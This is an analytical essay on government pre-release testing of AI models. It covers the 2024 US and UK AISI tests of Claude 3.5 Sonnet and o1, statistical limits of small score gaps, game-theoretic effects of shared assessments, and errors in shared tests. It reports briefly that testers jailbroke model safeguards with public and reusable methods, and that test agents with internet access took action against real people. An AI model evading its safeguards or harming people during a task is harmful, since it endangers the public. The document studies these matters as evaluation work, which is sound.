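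The most direct evidence of why a model went untested would be a log of requests and offers, with dates and model versions. An offer that the institute turned down would point to a lack of capacity, and a request that a developer refused would point to reluctance. Neither institute publishes such a log, but the pattern of untested models offers some clues. A shortage of testers should affect all developers, especially when several release models at once, and it should ease when the budget grows. If developers are reluctant, the same companies or kinds of model should go untested whatever the budget.

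Even a clear refusal would not prove adverse selection, which also requires the missing models to be more dangerous than the ones submitted. Economists test for adverse selection in insurance by checking whether people who buy more cover make more claims. Testers could similarly compare submitted and unsubmitted models by giving both the same capability and safeguard tests after release. They would have to choose the models at random. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates to be the best open-weight models at hacking. That method is sensible for spotting threats, but it would make unsubmitted models look more dangerous than they typically are.

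The government was asking for Meta's models in June 2026, so lack of capacity does not explain their absence. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company was avoiding scrutiny or haggling over terms. Neither explanation fits Kimi K3 well. Its developer is Chinese and has obvious reasons not to give an unreleased model to an American agency, however safe the model is, and the White House framework would have exempted Kimi K3 anyway because it is an open-weight model.

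## The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published a detailed technical report on each. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show what a government test consists of and how much a developer can learn from one.

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November, 28 days later. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the results came out on 18 December, 13 days later, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each developer received the initial findings before releasing its model, but the first customers did not have them. OpenAI could also read the Sonnet results 16 days before it released o1.

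### Separate tests under one name

In the joint tests, the two institutes ran what NIST calls "separate but complementary tests". Each chose its own tasks, ran them and wrote up its own findings, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

According to US AISI and UK AISI's technical report on Sonnet, the model worked as an agent in most of the tests, meaning that it could use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. At each step, the testing software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model proposed an action. The software ran it on an isolated virtual machine, added the output to the record and started the next step. The tools included a command line, Python and, for hacking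 tasks, a program for analysing compiled software.

Staff first ran the agent on practice tasks, read the transcripts for problems that might be limiting the model's performance, and adjusted the prompts and tools. Then they ran the full set of tasks. Some problems remained with o1, so they made more fixes and ran the full set again.

The hacking tasks followed the "capture the flag" format, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and capped each attempt at 100 messages. Its headline score, Pass@10, is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once. This makes sense for hacking because an attacker can usually tell whether an attempt has worked and try again if it hasn't, but it counts a challenge solved once by luck the same as one solved every time.

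The institutes compared the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its June 2024 predecessor and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For the o1 test, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the reference models. Customers could already use all of the reference models, so the comparisons showed roughly what a new release would add to the capabilities on the market. The Sonnet comparison was uneven because the institutes had tuned their agents mainly to the two versions of Sonnet. They did this to avoid underestimating the new model, and acknowledged that it could create arbitrary differences between models.

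### Opposite rankings on hacking

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. UK AISI used 47 tasks: 15 from another competition and 32 of its own private tasks, which are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. Expert reviewers rated each UK AISI task by the skill a person would need to complete it. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience.

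The table gives the main published scores, including those for software and AI development. "Sonnet" means the upgraded version.

| Test | Sonnet | Best reference for Sonnet | o1 | Best reference for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| UK hacking, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| US AI development | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
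| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On hacking, the two halves ranked the models in opposite directions. Sonnet was slightly behind the best reference model on the American challenges and ahead of it on the British apprentice-level tasks. o1 was ahead on the American challenges and behind on the British tasks. (A summary in the o1 technical report gives its British apprentice score as 46%, but this appears to be a misprint, since the results section and NIST's announcement both give 36%.)

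### A difference of one task

With 40 challenges, 32.5% is 13 solved and 35% is 14. Two reference models, the older Sonnet and o1-preview, solved 14, but each solved its extra challenge in only one of ten attempts. If US AISI had ranked the models by average success per attempt, the upgraded Sonnet would have come first, with 26.5% against 25.8% for o1-preview and 25.3% for the older Sonnet. The British result was just as close, since the Sonnet test had 14 apprentice-level tasks and 36% against 29% is five tasks against four.

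A confidence interval shows how little such a gap can establish. Suppose that the 40 American challenges are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is then

√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.106,

or 10.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, which here is 21 points. Sonnet's true position could therefore be anywhere from 23 points behind the reference model to 18 points ahead. For the 14 British tasks, the margin is about 35 points either way. To shrink the American margin to the 2.5 points that separated the models, US AISI would have needed around 2,700 challenges.

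This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the scores as if the models had faced different challenges when they faced the same ones. Comparing the models challenge by challenge removes much of the luck in which challenges the testers chose. The two Sonnets had the same result on 39 of the 40 challenges, and the one difference is no basis for ranking them.

o1's lead on the American set stands up better. It solved 18 challenges, including all 14 that the best reference models solved. If o1 and one of those models were equally good, and each disagreement between them were a coin toss, all four would fall the same way one time in eight. That is suggestive, though well short of proof. Three of o1's successes were cryptography challenges that no other model solved. It solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in only one. Cryptography made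 up 15 of the 40 American challenges, so a model that had improved mainly at cryptography could do well there without doing better on the British tasks. The opposite rankings for o1 may therefore reflect a real difference between the two task sets as well as chance.

The best evidence of how unstable the small gaps were is the new scores for the older models in the institutes' technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)). On the same 40 American challenges, the upgraded Sonnet rose from 32.5% to 35% and the older Sonnet fell from 35% to 32.5%, reversing their order. On the British apprentice-level tasks, the upgraded Sonnet rose from 36% to 46%. UK AISI counted 13 such tasks this time, one fewer than before. If it had compared o1 with the Sonnet score it published in November, the two models would have tied at 36%.

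The institutes warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error, and their charts include error bars. But these bars show only one standard error, or roughly 68% confidence, and don't account for the effect of using a different agent design. In their July 2026 chart for Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI used 95% intervals, which would be nearly twice as wide for the same data.

The tests were large enough to distinguish a clearly weaker model from a stronger one, but not to rank the leading models. GPT-4o solved 52% of the 29 British non-expert tasks, compared with 90% for Sonnet, and none of the apprentice-level tasks.

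### What the models could not do

The models' failures were probably more useful than their rankings for a release decision in 2024. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each challenge in competition, from two minutes to about 25 hours. None of the models solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

UK AISI also tested whether a little human help would let Sonnet complete tasks it had failed. On one difficult task with three security flaws, Sonnet consistently found two of them but could not complete the central part of the attack, even with hints. On an easier task, it sometimes suggested the right flaw but failed to write working code when staff supplied the strategy and part of the program. Such checks make it less likely that evaluators overlooked a model that was close to succeeding.

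Still, the institutes could not say how much more the models might do with greater effort. Sonnet gained less than one percentage point when its message limit rose from 50 to 100, while o1 kept solving more challenges as it used more messages. Only two of the British tasks required expert skill, and none required the skill of a state hacking team.

Government hacking tests are on a larger scale in 2026. UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, and it now simulates attacks on whole networks, as in The Last Ones. Its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's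 *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The difference between the models is clear, although results from one simulated network are weak evidence of how they would fare against others. More realistic tests also bring new dangers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents with internet access took action against real people during a hacking test. The institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

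### Biology

US AISI tested both models on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research that biologists with PhD-level training had also answered. Sonnet scored well below these experts on most of the question sets without extra software. When given tools for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences. o1 approached the experts' level with the same kind of tools.

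Multiple-choice questions can overstate a model's ability, because it may find the answer by eliminating the other options. To check this, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the models had to answer without options, and scores generally fell. Part of the drop came from strict marking, since many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

These questions tested general research skills and did not ask about biological weapons, so US AISI was unsure how the scores related to real danger. Because UK AISI withheld its biology findings in both exercises, outsiders can tell whether the two institutes agreed about hacking but not about biology.

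### Software and AI development

Governments test whether models can improve other AI systems partly because such models could help someone build a dangerous system. US AISI asked the models to make machine-learning programs faster or more accurate. It scored the unimproved program as 0% and the best human result as 100%.

The upgraded Sonnet scored 57%, compared with 48% for the best reference model, but US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the older Sonnet. For the o1 exercise, US AISI raised the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100, and averaged over eight tasks instead of nine. The upgraded Sonnet then scored 49%, and the older one dropped from 46% to 30%. A developer comparing scores across the two reports could easily have mistaken a change in the test for a change in the model.

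o1's ranking depended on the measure here too. It averaged 48%, about level with the best reference models at 49%. When US AISI counted only the best of ten attempts, o1 came first with 81%, ahead of o1-preview at 78% and the upgraded Sonnet at 73%.

UK AISI set a wider range of tasks, from finding information to repairing faulty servers, some of which would take a human expert several hours. Sonnet led narrowly on software engineering and by more on general reasoning. UK AISI cautioned that it had not run some tasks the intended number of times, and may have recorded a few technical faults as failures by the model.

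o1 did much worse than Sonnet on software engineering, but it had an obvious handicap. The early version that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes in calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, which helped without removing the problem. In one British test, where the model had to cope with tools that might malfunction, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%. It's unlikely that OpenAI's newer model was really that much less capable. US AISI and UK AISI said that a version better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

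### Safeguards

Both institutes got Sonnet to answer most of their malicious requests, largely with public jailbreaks. A method that UK AISI had developed against the older Sonnet also worked unchanged on the upgraded version, without noticeably reducing the quality of the model's answers. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards it tested would not reliably stop a determined attacker. The institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

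The tests covered only the safeguards built into the model, not other measures a company can take, such as watching for suspicious accounts or restricting who gets access. The institutes published no safeguard results for o1, and the version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

### What a developer could conclude

The institutes did not set a pass mark. They stated in both reports that no one should read the results as a sign that a model was safe or suitable for release.

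Anthropic could still conclude that the upgraded Sonnet was about as good at hacking as models already on sale, so releasing it was unlikely to give attackers a large new advantage. It could also conclude that refusals would not hold back a skilled attacker. Weak safeguards are easier to accept on a model with modest abilities, but a later model with the same safeguards and much greater abilities would need a different decision.

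OpenAI had less useful evidence. The cryptography results were a reason to examine o1's hacking ability more closely, but its low scores elsewhere offered little reassurance because the tested version had trouble using tools, and OpenAI could not assume that the released model would have the same weakness.

Neither company could use these scores to work out the probability or size of any harm, because the tests did not cover attackers' intentions or their targets' defences. The institutes also expected users to discover techniques the tests had missed.

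Comparing new models with those already on the market can also hide a large increase in capability. The upgraded Sonnet became a reference model for o1 about six weeks after its own release. If each new model only has to be about as capable as the last few, small increases can add up without any single release looking unusual.

The findings also allowed the kind of disagreement that a common assessment should reduce. Someone who wanted to release Sonnet could cite the American figures to argue that it was no better at hacking than its rivals, and a more cautious colleague could cite the British figures to argue that it was better, but both would have been relying on a difference of one task.

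## How a shared assessment changes separate decisions

Testers could give every developer a single estimate of how much good or harm a release would do, instead of two conflicting rankings. A simple calculation shows how much this could restrain the most optimistic developer, and with what drawbacks.

### Five developers and a harmful release

In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, each actor goes ahead if its own noisy estimate of the action's value is above zero. Suppose five developers are considering the same release, and its true value is −1. The errors in the developers' estimates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in Bostrom and colleagues' examples.

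A developer releases by mistake if its error is greater than 1. A normal error stays below 1 about 84.1% of the time, so each developer makes this mistake with a probability of about 16%. If the five errors are independent, the chance that every developer holds back is

0.841⁵ ≈ 0.42,

and the chance that at least one releases is 58%. For N developers and a true value of V, the formula is 1 − F(−V)ᴺ, where F(x) is the chance that an error falls below x.

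Now suppose all five replace their own estimates with one shared assessment that is just as noisy. Its error is greater than 1 only 16% of the time, so the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to 16%. But when the error is that large, all five release.

A more sensible developer would average the shared assessment with its own estimate. If the shared error is s and the developer's own error is e, the average is wrong by (s + e) ÷ 2, and the developer releases if s + e is greater than 2. When s is 0, a developer releases only if its own error is above 2. That happens 2.3% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the five releases is 11%. This chance rises to 58% when s is 1 and 97% when s is 2. Large values of s are rare, and weighting each value by how often it occurs gives an overall chance of about 24%.

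| What each developer relies on | At least one releases | All five release | Average number of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own estimate | 58% | 0.01% | 0.79 |
| The shared assessment | 16% | 16% | 0.79 |
| The average of the two | 24% | 0.4% | 0.39 |

The first two rows have the same average number of releases. Replacing five separate estimates with one equally noisy estimate makes mistakes happen on fewer occasions but affect several decisions at once, so the average total does not fall.

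Averaging reduces the expected number of releases only because two estimates are more accurate than one. If each developer averaged two private estimates and shared nothing, the expected number would still be 0.39, and the chance of at least one release would be 34%. The second estimate therefore lowers that chance from 58% to 34%. Sharing one of the estimates lowers it further, to 24%, because the developers' mistakes then coincide more often.

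With a beneficial model, one with a value of +1, the mistake is to hold it back. If the developers use only the shared assessment, all five make this mistake 16% of the time. If they average the assessment with their own judgement, all five make it only 0.4% of the time, so very few good releases are lost.

The developers could also become more cautious without a shared test. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, instead of above 0. If the five developers used that threshold, at least one would release the harmful model 11% of the time and the beneficial model 97% of the time. On these figures, extra caution restrains the group more than averaging does, but it works only if every developer adopts it.

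### Better tests and costlier mistakes

A real shared assessment may be more or less accurate than a developer's own. The table below varies the standard deviation of the shared error and keeps that of the private errors at 1. In the last two columns, each developer gives more weight to the more precise estimate. Precision is one divided by the variance, so doubling the standard deviation cuts precision to a quarter.

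| Standard deviation of shared error | At least one releases, shared assessment only | Average releases, shared assessment only | At least one releases, both estimates | Average releases, both estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.11 | 3.5% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.79 | 24% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.54 | 45% | 0.66 |

Even a poor assessment lowers the chance that anyone releases the harmful model below the original 58%. Deciding for everyone with a single coin toss would lower it to 50%. But developers who relied on the poor assessment alone would release about twice as many harmful models on average as developers who ignored it.

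Whether that matters depends on how much harm the extra releases do. Count the first harmful release as one unit of harm and each further release as c units. The expected harm is then

P + c × (M − P),

where P is the chance of at least one release and M is the average number of releases.

If c is 0, only the first release causes harm, which is a reasonable approximation when criminals need just one capable model. Relying only on a shared assessment of equal accuracy cuts the expected harm from 0.58 to 0.16. If c is 1, each release does the same damage, as it might if every model had its own chance of causing a serious accident. The expected harm is 0.79 with or without the shared assessment. If c is 2, perhaps because several releases at once overwhelm the people repairing software, the shared assessment increases the expected harm from 1.01 to 1.43.

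Averaging lowers the expected harm in all these cases, to 0.24, 0.39 and 0.55. It does better than relying only on the shared assessment once each extra release does more than about a sixth as much damage as the first. When the assessment is poor, as in the bottom row, relying only on it is worse than having no test at all if c is above about a quarter.

These comparisons assume that developers' errors are independent before the test, which favors the test. If their private errors already had a correlation of 0.5, then without any test at least one developer would release 41% of the time, so the test would have less of the curse to remove.

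Correlation also makes agreement less informative. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The chance that all 14 advisers on a panel are wrong together is about 1 in 20 million if they are independent, but about 1.5% if the hidden variables behind their answers have a correlation of 0.5. At least two advisers take each side on 63% of questions in the correlated panel, compared with 95% in the independent one. Agreement among five developers who had all read the same government report would be similarly weak evidence.

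### When each developer has a different model

So far the five developers have been judging the same release. Usually each developer has built its own model, so testing one model provides less information about the others.

Suppose testers assess developer A's model with a standard error of 1, and developer B wants to use the result to judge its own model. B has to allow for the difference between the two models as well as the error in the test. If that difference has a standard deviation of 1.73, the result is only as informative to B as a direct test with a standard error of 2. B should give it a weight of one-fifth, instead of the one-half it would give an equally precise test of its own model. Using the result lowers B's chance of releasing a harmful model from 16% to 13%, whereas testing its own model directly would lower it to 8%.

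Some findings from testing one model apply to other models better than others do. If testers break the safeguards of every system they try, as UK AISI had done by December 2025, a developer with similar safeguards should expect the same result. A new attack method is useful to any company whose model might be vulnerable to it. One model's score on a hacking test is weak evidence about a model with different training and tools, unless that model was given the same test. When several models are given the same test, a flaw in it can mislead all their developers, even though each receives a separate score.

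### Giving a public signal too much weight

The calculation also assumes that developers want only to judge the release correctly. Some may also want to do roughly what their rivals do. Morris and Shin studied this combination of motives in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), with financial markets and central banks in mind. An investor, for example, wants to know what a company is worth and what other investors will think it is worth.

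In their model, many people each choose an action, a number a, and the ideal action is an unknown number θ. Everyone sees the same public signal y, with precision α, and each person also sees a private signal x, with precision β. All the errors are independent. Each person loses when their action is far from θ and when it is far from others' actions. The weight on matching others is r, between 0 and 1, and the weight on being right is 1 − r.

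The best action is therefore (1 − r) times one's own estimate of θ, plus r times one's estimate of the average action. Nobody can see the private signals that others have received, but everyone knows that they have seen y. This makes y more useful for predicting what people will do than for finding θ. Morris and Shin show that the only equilibrium action is

a = [αy + (1 − r)βx] ÷ [α + (1 − r)β].

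Someone who cared only about θ would use the weights α and β. The matching motive multiplies the weight on private information by 1 − r. If the two signals are equally precise, the public signal gets two-thirds of the weight instead of half when r is one-half, and four-fifths when r is three-quarters. The people in the model overreact to the public signal even though they are fully rational.

In the five-developer example, a two-thirds weight on the shared assessment would lower the chance of at least one harmful release from 24% to 19%. But the chance that all five release together would rise from 0.4% to 2.4%. The average number of harmful releases would also rise, from 0.39 to 0.45, because the developers would not make full use of what they know.

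Private information also becomes less valuable to each actor when everyone relies on the public signal. Morris and Shin point out that people then have less reason to gather their own. A developer that expected its rivals to follow the government's findings might spend less on its own tests for this reason alone.

### When better public information does harm

One person's success in matching the others comes at someone else's expense, so these gains and losses cancel out across the group. Morris and Shin therefore measure welfare by how close the actions are to θ. The expected squared error is

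[α + (1 − r)²β] ÷ [α + (1 − r)β]².

More precise private information always reduces this error. More precise public information increases it only if

α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

The right-hand side is positive only if r is above one-half, which means people care more about matching each other than about being right.

When r is three-quarters and private precision is 1, the expected squared error is 1 with no public signal. Adding a weak public signal raises the error, which peaks at 1.33 when public precision is one-eighth. The error then falls as the public signal improves, to 1 when public precision is one-half and to 0.68 when the two signals are equally precise. At equal precision, the public signal still reduces the error substantially, although people overuse it. Without the matching motive, the error would be 0.5.

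Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, used the original model to dispute the common reading of the paper as an argument against openness by central banks. The quantity (2r − 1)(1 − r) peaks at one-eighth, when r is three-quarters, so greater public precision does harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise. For most values of r, the ratio has to be higher still. He also showed that a public signal at least as precise as the private one is always better than no public signal. Central banks spend far more on economic data than any single investor does, so he thought the harmful case very unlikely in practice.

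Morris and Shin, with their colleague Tong, accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply to Svensson, but added that the public signal may still need to be quite precise to justify publishing it. Having the signal is better than having none only if its precision is above (2r − 1)β. If r is 0.9, for example, the signal has to be more than 80% as precise as private information.

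The reply also drops the assumption that public and private errors are independent. In its example, a central bank has two sources of data, one of which contains an error that also affects everyone's private information. The bank can publish its best estimate from both sources or a noisier figure that leaves out the contaminated source. With r at one-half and the shared error at full strength in the bank's data, the best estimate has half the variance of the noisier figure, but it leaves people's actions further from the truth, with an expected squared error of 0.39 instead of 0.35. Svensson considered a shared error of half that strength more realistic, and the best estimate then does better, with an expected squared error of 0.20.

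Svensson's comparison with central banks fits AI testing imperfectly. An institute may have a model for a few weeks, while its developer has worked on it for months and can inspect its training. The developer could easily know much more about its own model, though eight times the precision would still be a large advantage. Government testers are more likely to be ahead on classified threats and on comparisons between companies. Institutes and developers may also make the same errors, since they use some of the same public tests. A finding based on tasks the developer has never seen may therefore improve its decision more than a polished summary of evidence it already has.

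James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's conclusion becomes considerably stronger when the central bank intervenes directly in the economy as well as publishing information. The American government was in a similar position in 2026, when one part of it tested models and another restricted Anthropic's models through export controls.

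### Does competition make developers want to match each other?

All of this depends on whether r is above zero for AI developers. Their written policies suggest that it is, at least for safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. The company says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

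Anthropic once committed to pausing development if it could not put the necessary protections in place. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

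Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to delaying a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy also allows "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds relatively little to the danger other companies' systems already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

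A common assessment would provide evidence for this kind of argument. If a test shows that a rival's released model is just as dangerous, that result is a reason for caution about both models, but it also makes the second release easier to defend.

Economic theory is less clear about whether competition produces a matching motive. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. If the more advanced firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium among the strategies they compare is for both to race, and when it is high, both hold back. In between, either outcome can last because each firm has a matching motive, doing what it expects the other to do. A public finding could then change the firms' expectations of each other as well as inform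 them about the risk. If each firm knew that the other had seen the same alarming result, it might expect the other to slow down.

In the same model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is a reason to test AI systems before release, but testing would help with this only if rivals learned something from the results.

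Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one lab slows down, its rivals may either slow down too or speed up. In this model, labs compete for a commercial prize, and each also has a business that is valuable whether or not it wins. When the labs start level and one slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times as much as that business, where N is the number of labs. Otherwise they speed up. The prize must therefore be worth more than 3 times as much as the business when there are three labs, and more than 15 times as much when there are five. The labs in the model choose how much computing power to use for research, so the result applies only indirectly to release decisions.

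Gan also finds that labs offset part of their safety gains by moving faster. In the main scenario, three labs devote 5% of their computing power to safety and 50% to research on new capabilities, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, they increase the capabilities research share to 75%, and the risk falls only to about 54%. A reassuring government test could have a similar effect if developers treated it as permission to move faster.

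Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to match the other's restraint, even though both would be better off if both held back.

Developers may want to do the opposite of their rivals. A release can earn more when competitors are holding back, because customers have fewer alternatives. Morris and Shin show that people who want to differ from each other give too much weight to private information. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, likewise find across a wider class of economic models that wanting to match others makes people more sensitive to public information. If developers mainly want to stand apart, they will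 probably underuse a common test, and the most optimistic one will remain well ahead of the rest.

There is little behavioural evidence on how a shared assessment affects release decisions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a repeated race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but built up risk. Their choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk. If company leaders behave the same way, a new finding about danger will influence them less than news that a rival has pulled ahead. However, a laboratory game is weak evidence of how a company with lawyers, a board and a reputation to protect would act.

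Anthropic has also slowed down on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), quotes the essay's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, and a company that cared only about matching its rivals would not have made it. But Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

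Morris and Shin's model probably fits decisions about safeguards better than decisions about release. Actions in the model vary continuously, as the strength of a company's safeguards roughly does, and the companies' policies tie their safeguards to what rivals do. If one overly optimistic public finding led every developer to adopt the same level of protection, all of their models would be underprotected at once. The reward for being first may matter more than any wish to match rivals when a company decides whether to release a model.

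## Errors that a common test passes to every developer

The five-developer calculation used a single number for the error in a shared assessment. In a real test, that error comes from how the testers choose tasks, run the model and mark its answers, and repeating the test reduces only part of it.

### Random and systematic error

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so the score from a single run depends partly on luck. For its Trends Report, AISI usually ran each task ten times on each model, which cuts this random error to about a third of what it would be with a single run.

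Systematic error pushes every run in the same direction. Suppose that a missing software tool lowers a model's score by 10 percentage points, and that luck typically moves the score of a single run by another 10 points up or down. After n runs, the typical total error is

√(10² + 10² ÷ n).

| Runs | Error from luck | Error from the missing tool | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 14.1 points |
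| 4 | 5 points | 10 points | 11.2 points |
| 25 | 2 points | 10 points | 10.2 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 10 points | 10.0 points |

After 100 runs, the score has a narrow margin of error but is still about 10 points too low. Every developer may trust it because it looks so precise.

The choice of tasks adds uncertainty that repeating the same tasks cannot remove. NIST guidance covered by Executive Gov distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across a wider population of similar ones. Testers need more questions to estimate the wider figure precisely. Even a very large set misleads if it measures the wrong thing. CAISI gives the example of claiming that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only its accuracy at answering maths problems.

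### Weak elicitation

Testers who have a model for only a few days may run it with poorly suited tools. AISI spent two weeks improving one model's tools and instructions, which raised its hacking score. With AISI's best set-up, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens that an unimproved set-up needed. A tester with a fixed budget and basic tools could therefore miss an ability that a well-prepared attacker could get at a much lower cost.

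Users also keep improving their tools after a release. In late 2024, the best tools built by outsiders raised the average success rate on SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering problems, by almost 40% over the best model using only basic tools. The gap had narrowed in AISI's latest figures, but the institute could not tell whether better tools had stopped mattering or the test had become too easy to show a difference.

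If poor tools hold back every model by a similar amount, comparisons with reference models will still be roughly right. But the absolute scores will be too low, which is a bigger problem for a developer that wants to know whether its model can complete an attack at all. The developer can correct this by running its own, longer tests, provided it doesn't treat the government's score as the upper limit of what the model can do.

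### Test tasks in the training data

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. A model can then recall a solution instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a certain kind of hacking challenge without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to 8 of the 40 in a test. It will get those 8 right and about 30% of the other 32, for a score of about 44%. Repeating the test would give the same inflated score. If rival models were trained on the same web pages, their scores will be inflated too, and comparing them will not reveal the problem.

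It is unclear how much leaked tasks have raised scores in government tests, and neither institute appears to have published an estimate. The joint tests of 2024 used both public and private tasks, but the gaps between scores on the two were too small, and the tasks too different, to separate memorization from skill.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so testers often use language models to grade open-ended answers. AISI uses them to score laboratory instructions from 1 to 10 and to grade answers to troubleshooting questions. Using several graders guards against errors only if the graders make different mistakes.

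*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the agreement rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

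Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges of the others. A judge that shares a model's wrong answer marks that answer correct, so weaker models scored too high. A stronger model lost marks whenever it correctly answered a question that the judge got wrong. A new frontier model may well be better than the model that grades it. This error would then hide part of its ability.

The judges in that experiment had only their own answers to mark against. AISI's graders of laboratory instructions use a detailed marking scheme, and the institute checked some of the scores by having the instructions carried out in a real laboratory. A marking scheme should help, but it does not remove shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with cheaper, faster grading systems called decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of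 one decision model's confident errors, including its tendency to mark work lower than human raters did. More expensive versions did not solve the problem.

In a panel of ten model judges studied by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. That sounds low, but it made the panel worth only about 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula for the effective size of a panel of n judges with an average correlation of ρ gives the same result:

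n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors. They recommend checking the judges against a small set of answers that people have marked reliably.

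### Dangers that nobody tested

A developer may take a good result in one domain as reassurance about others. AISI found that its experts could need much longer to jailbreak a model for help with biological misuse than to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Companies had put the most work into their biological safeguards, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The seven hours that AISI's experts needed to break one model's biological safeguards would therefore be a poor guide to how well that model resisted, for example, requests about fraud.

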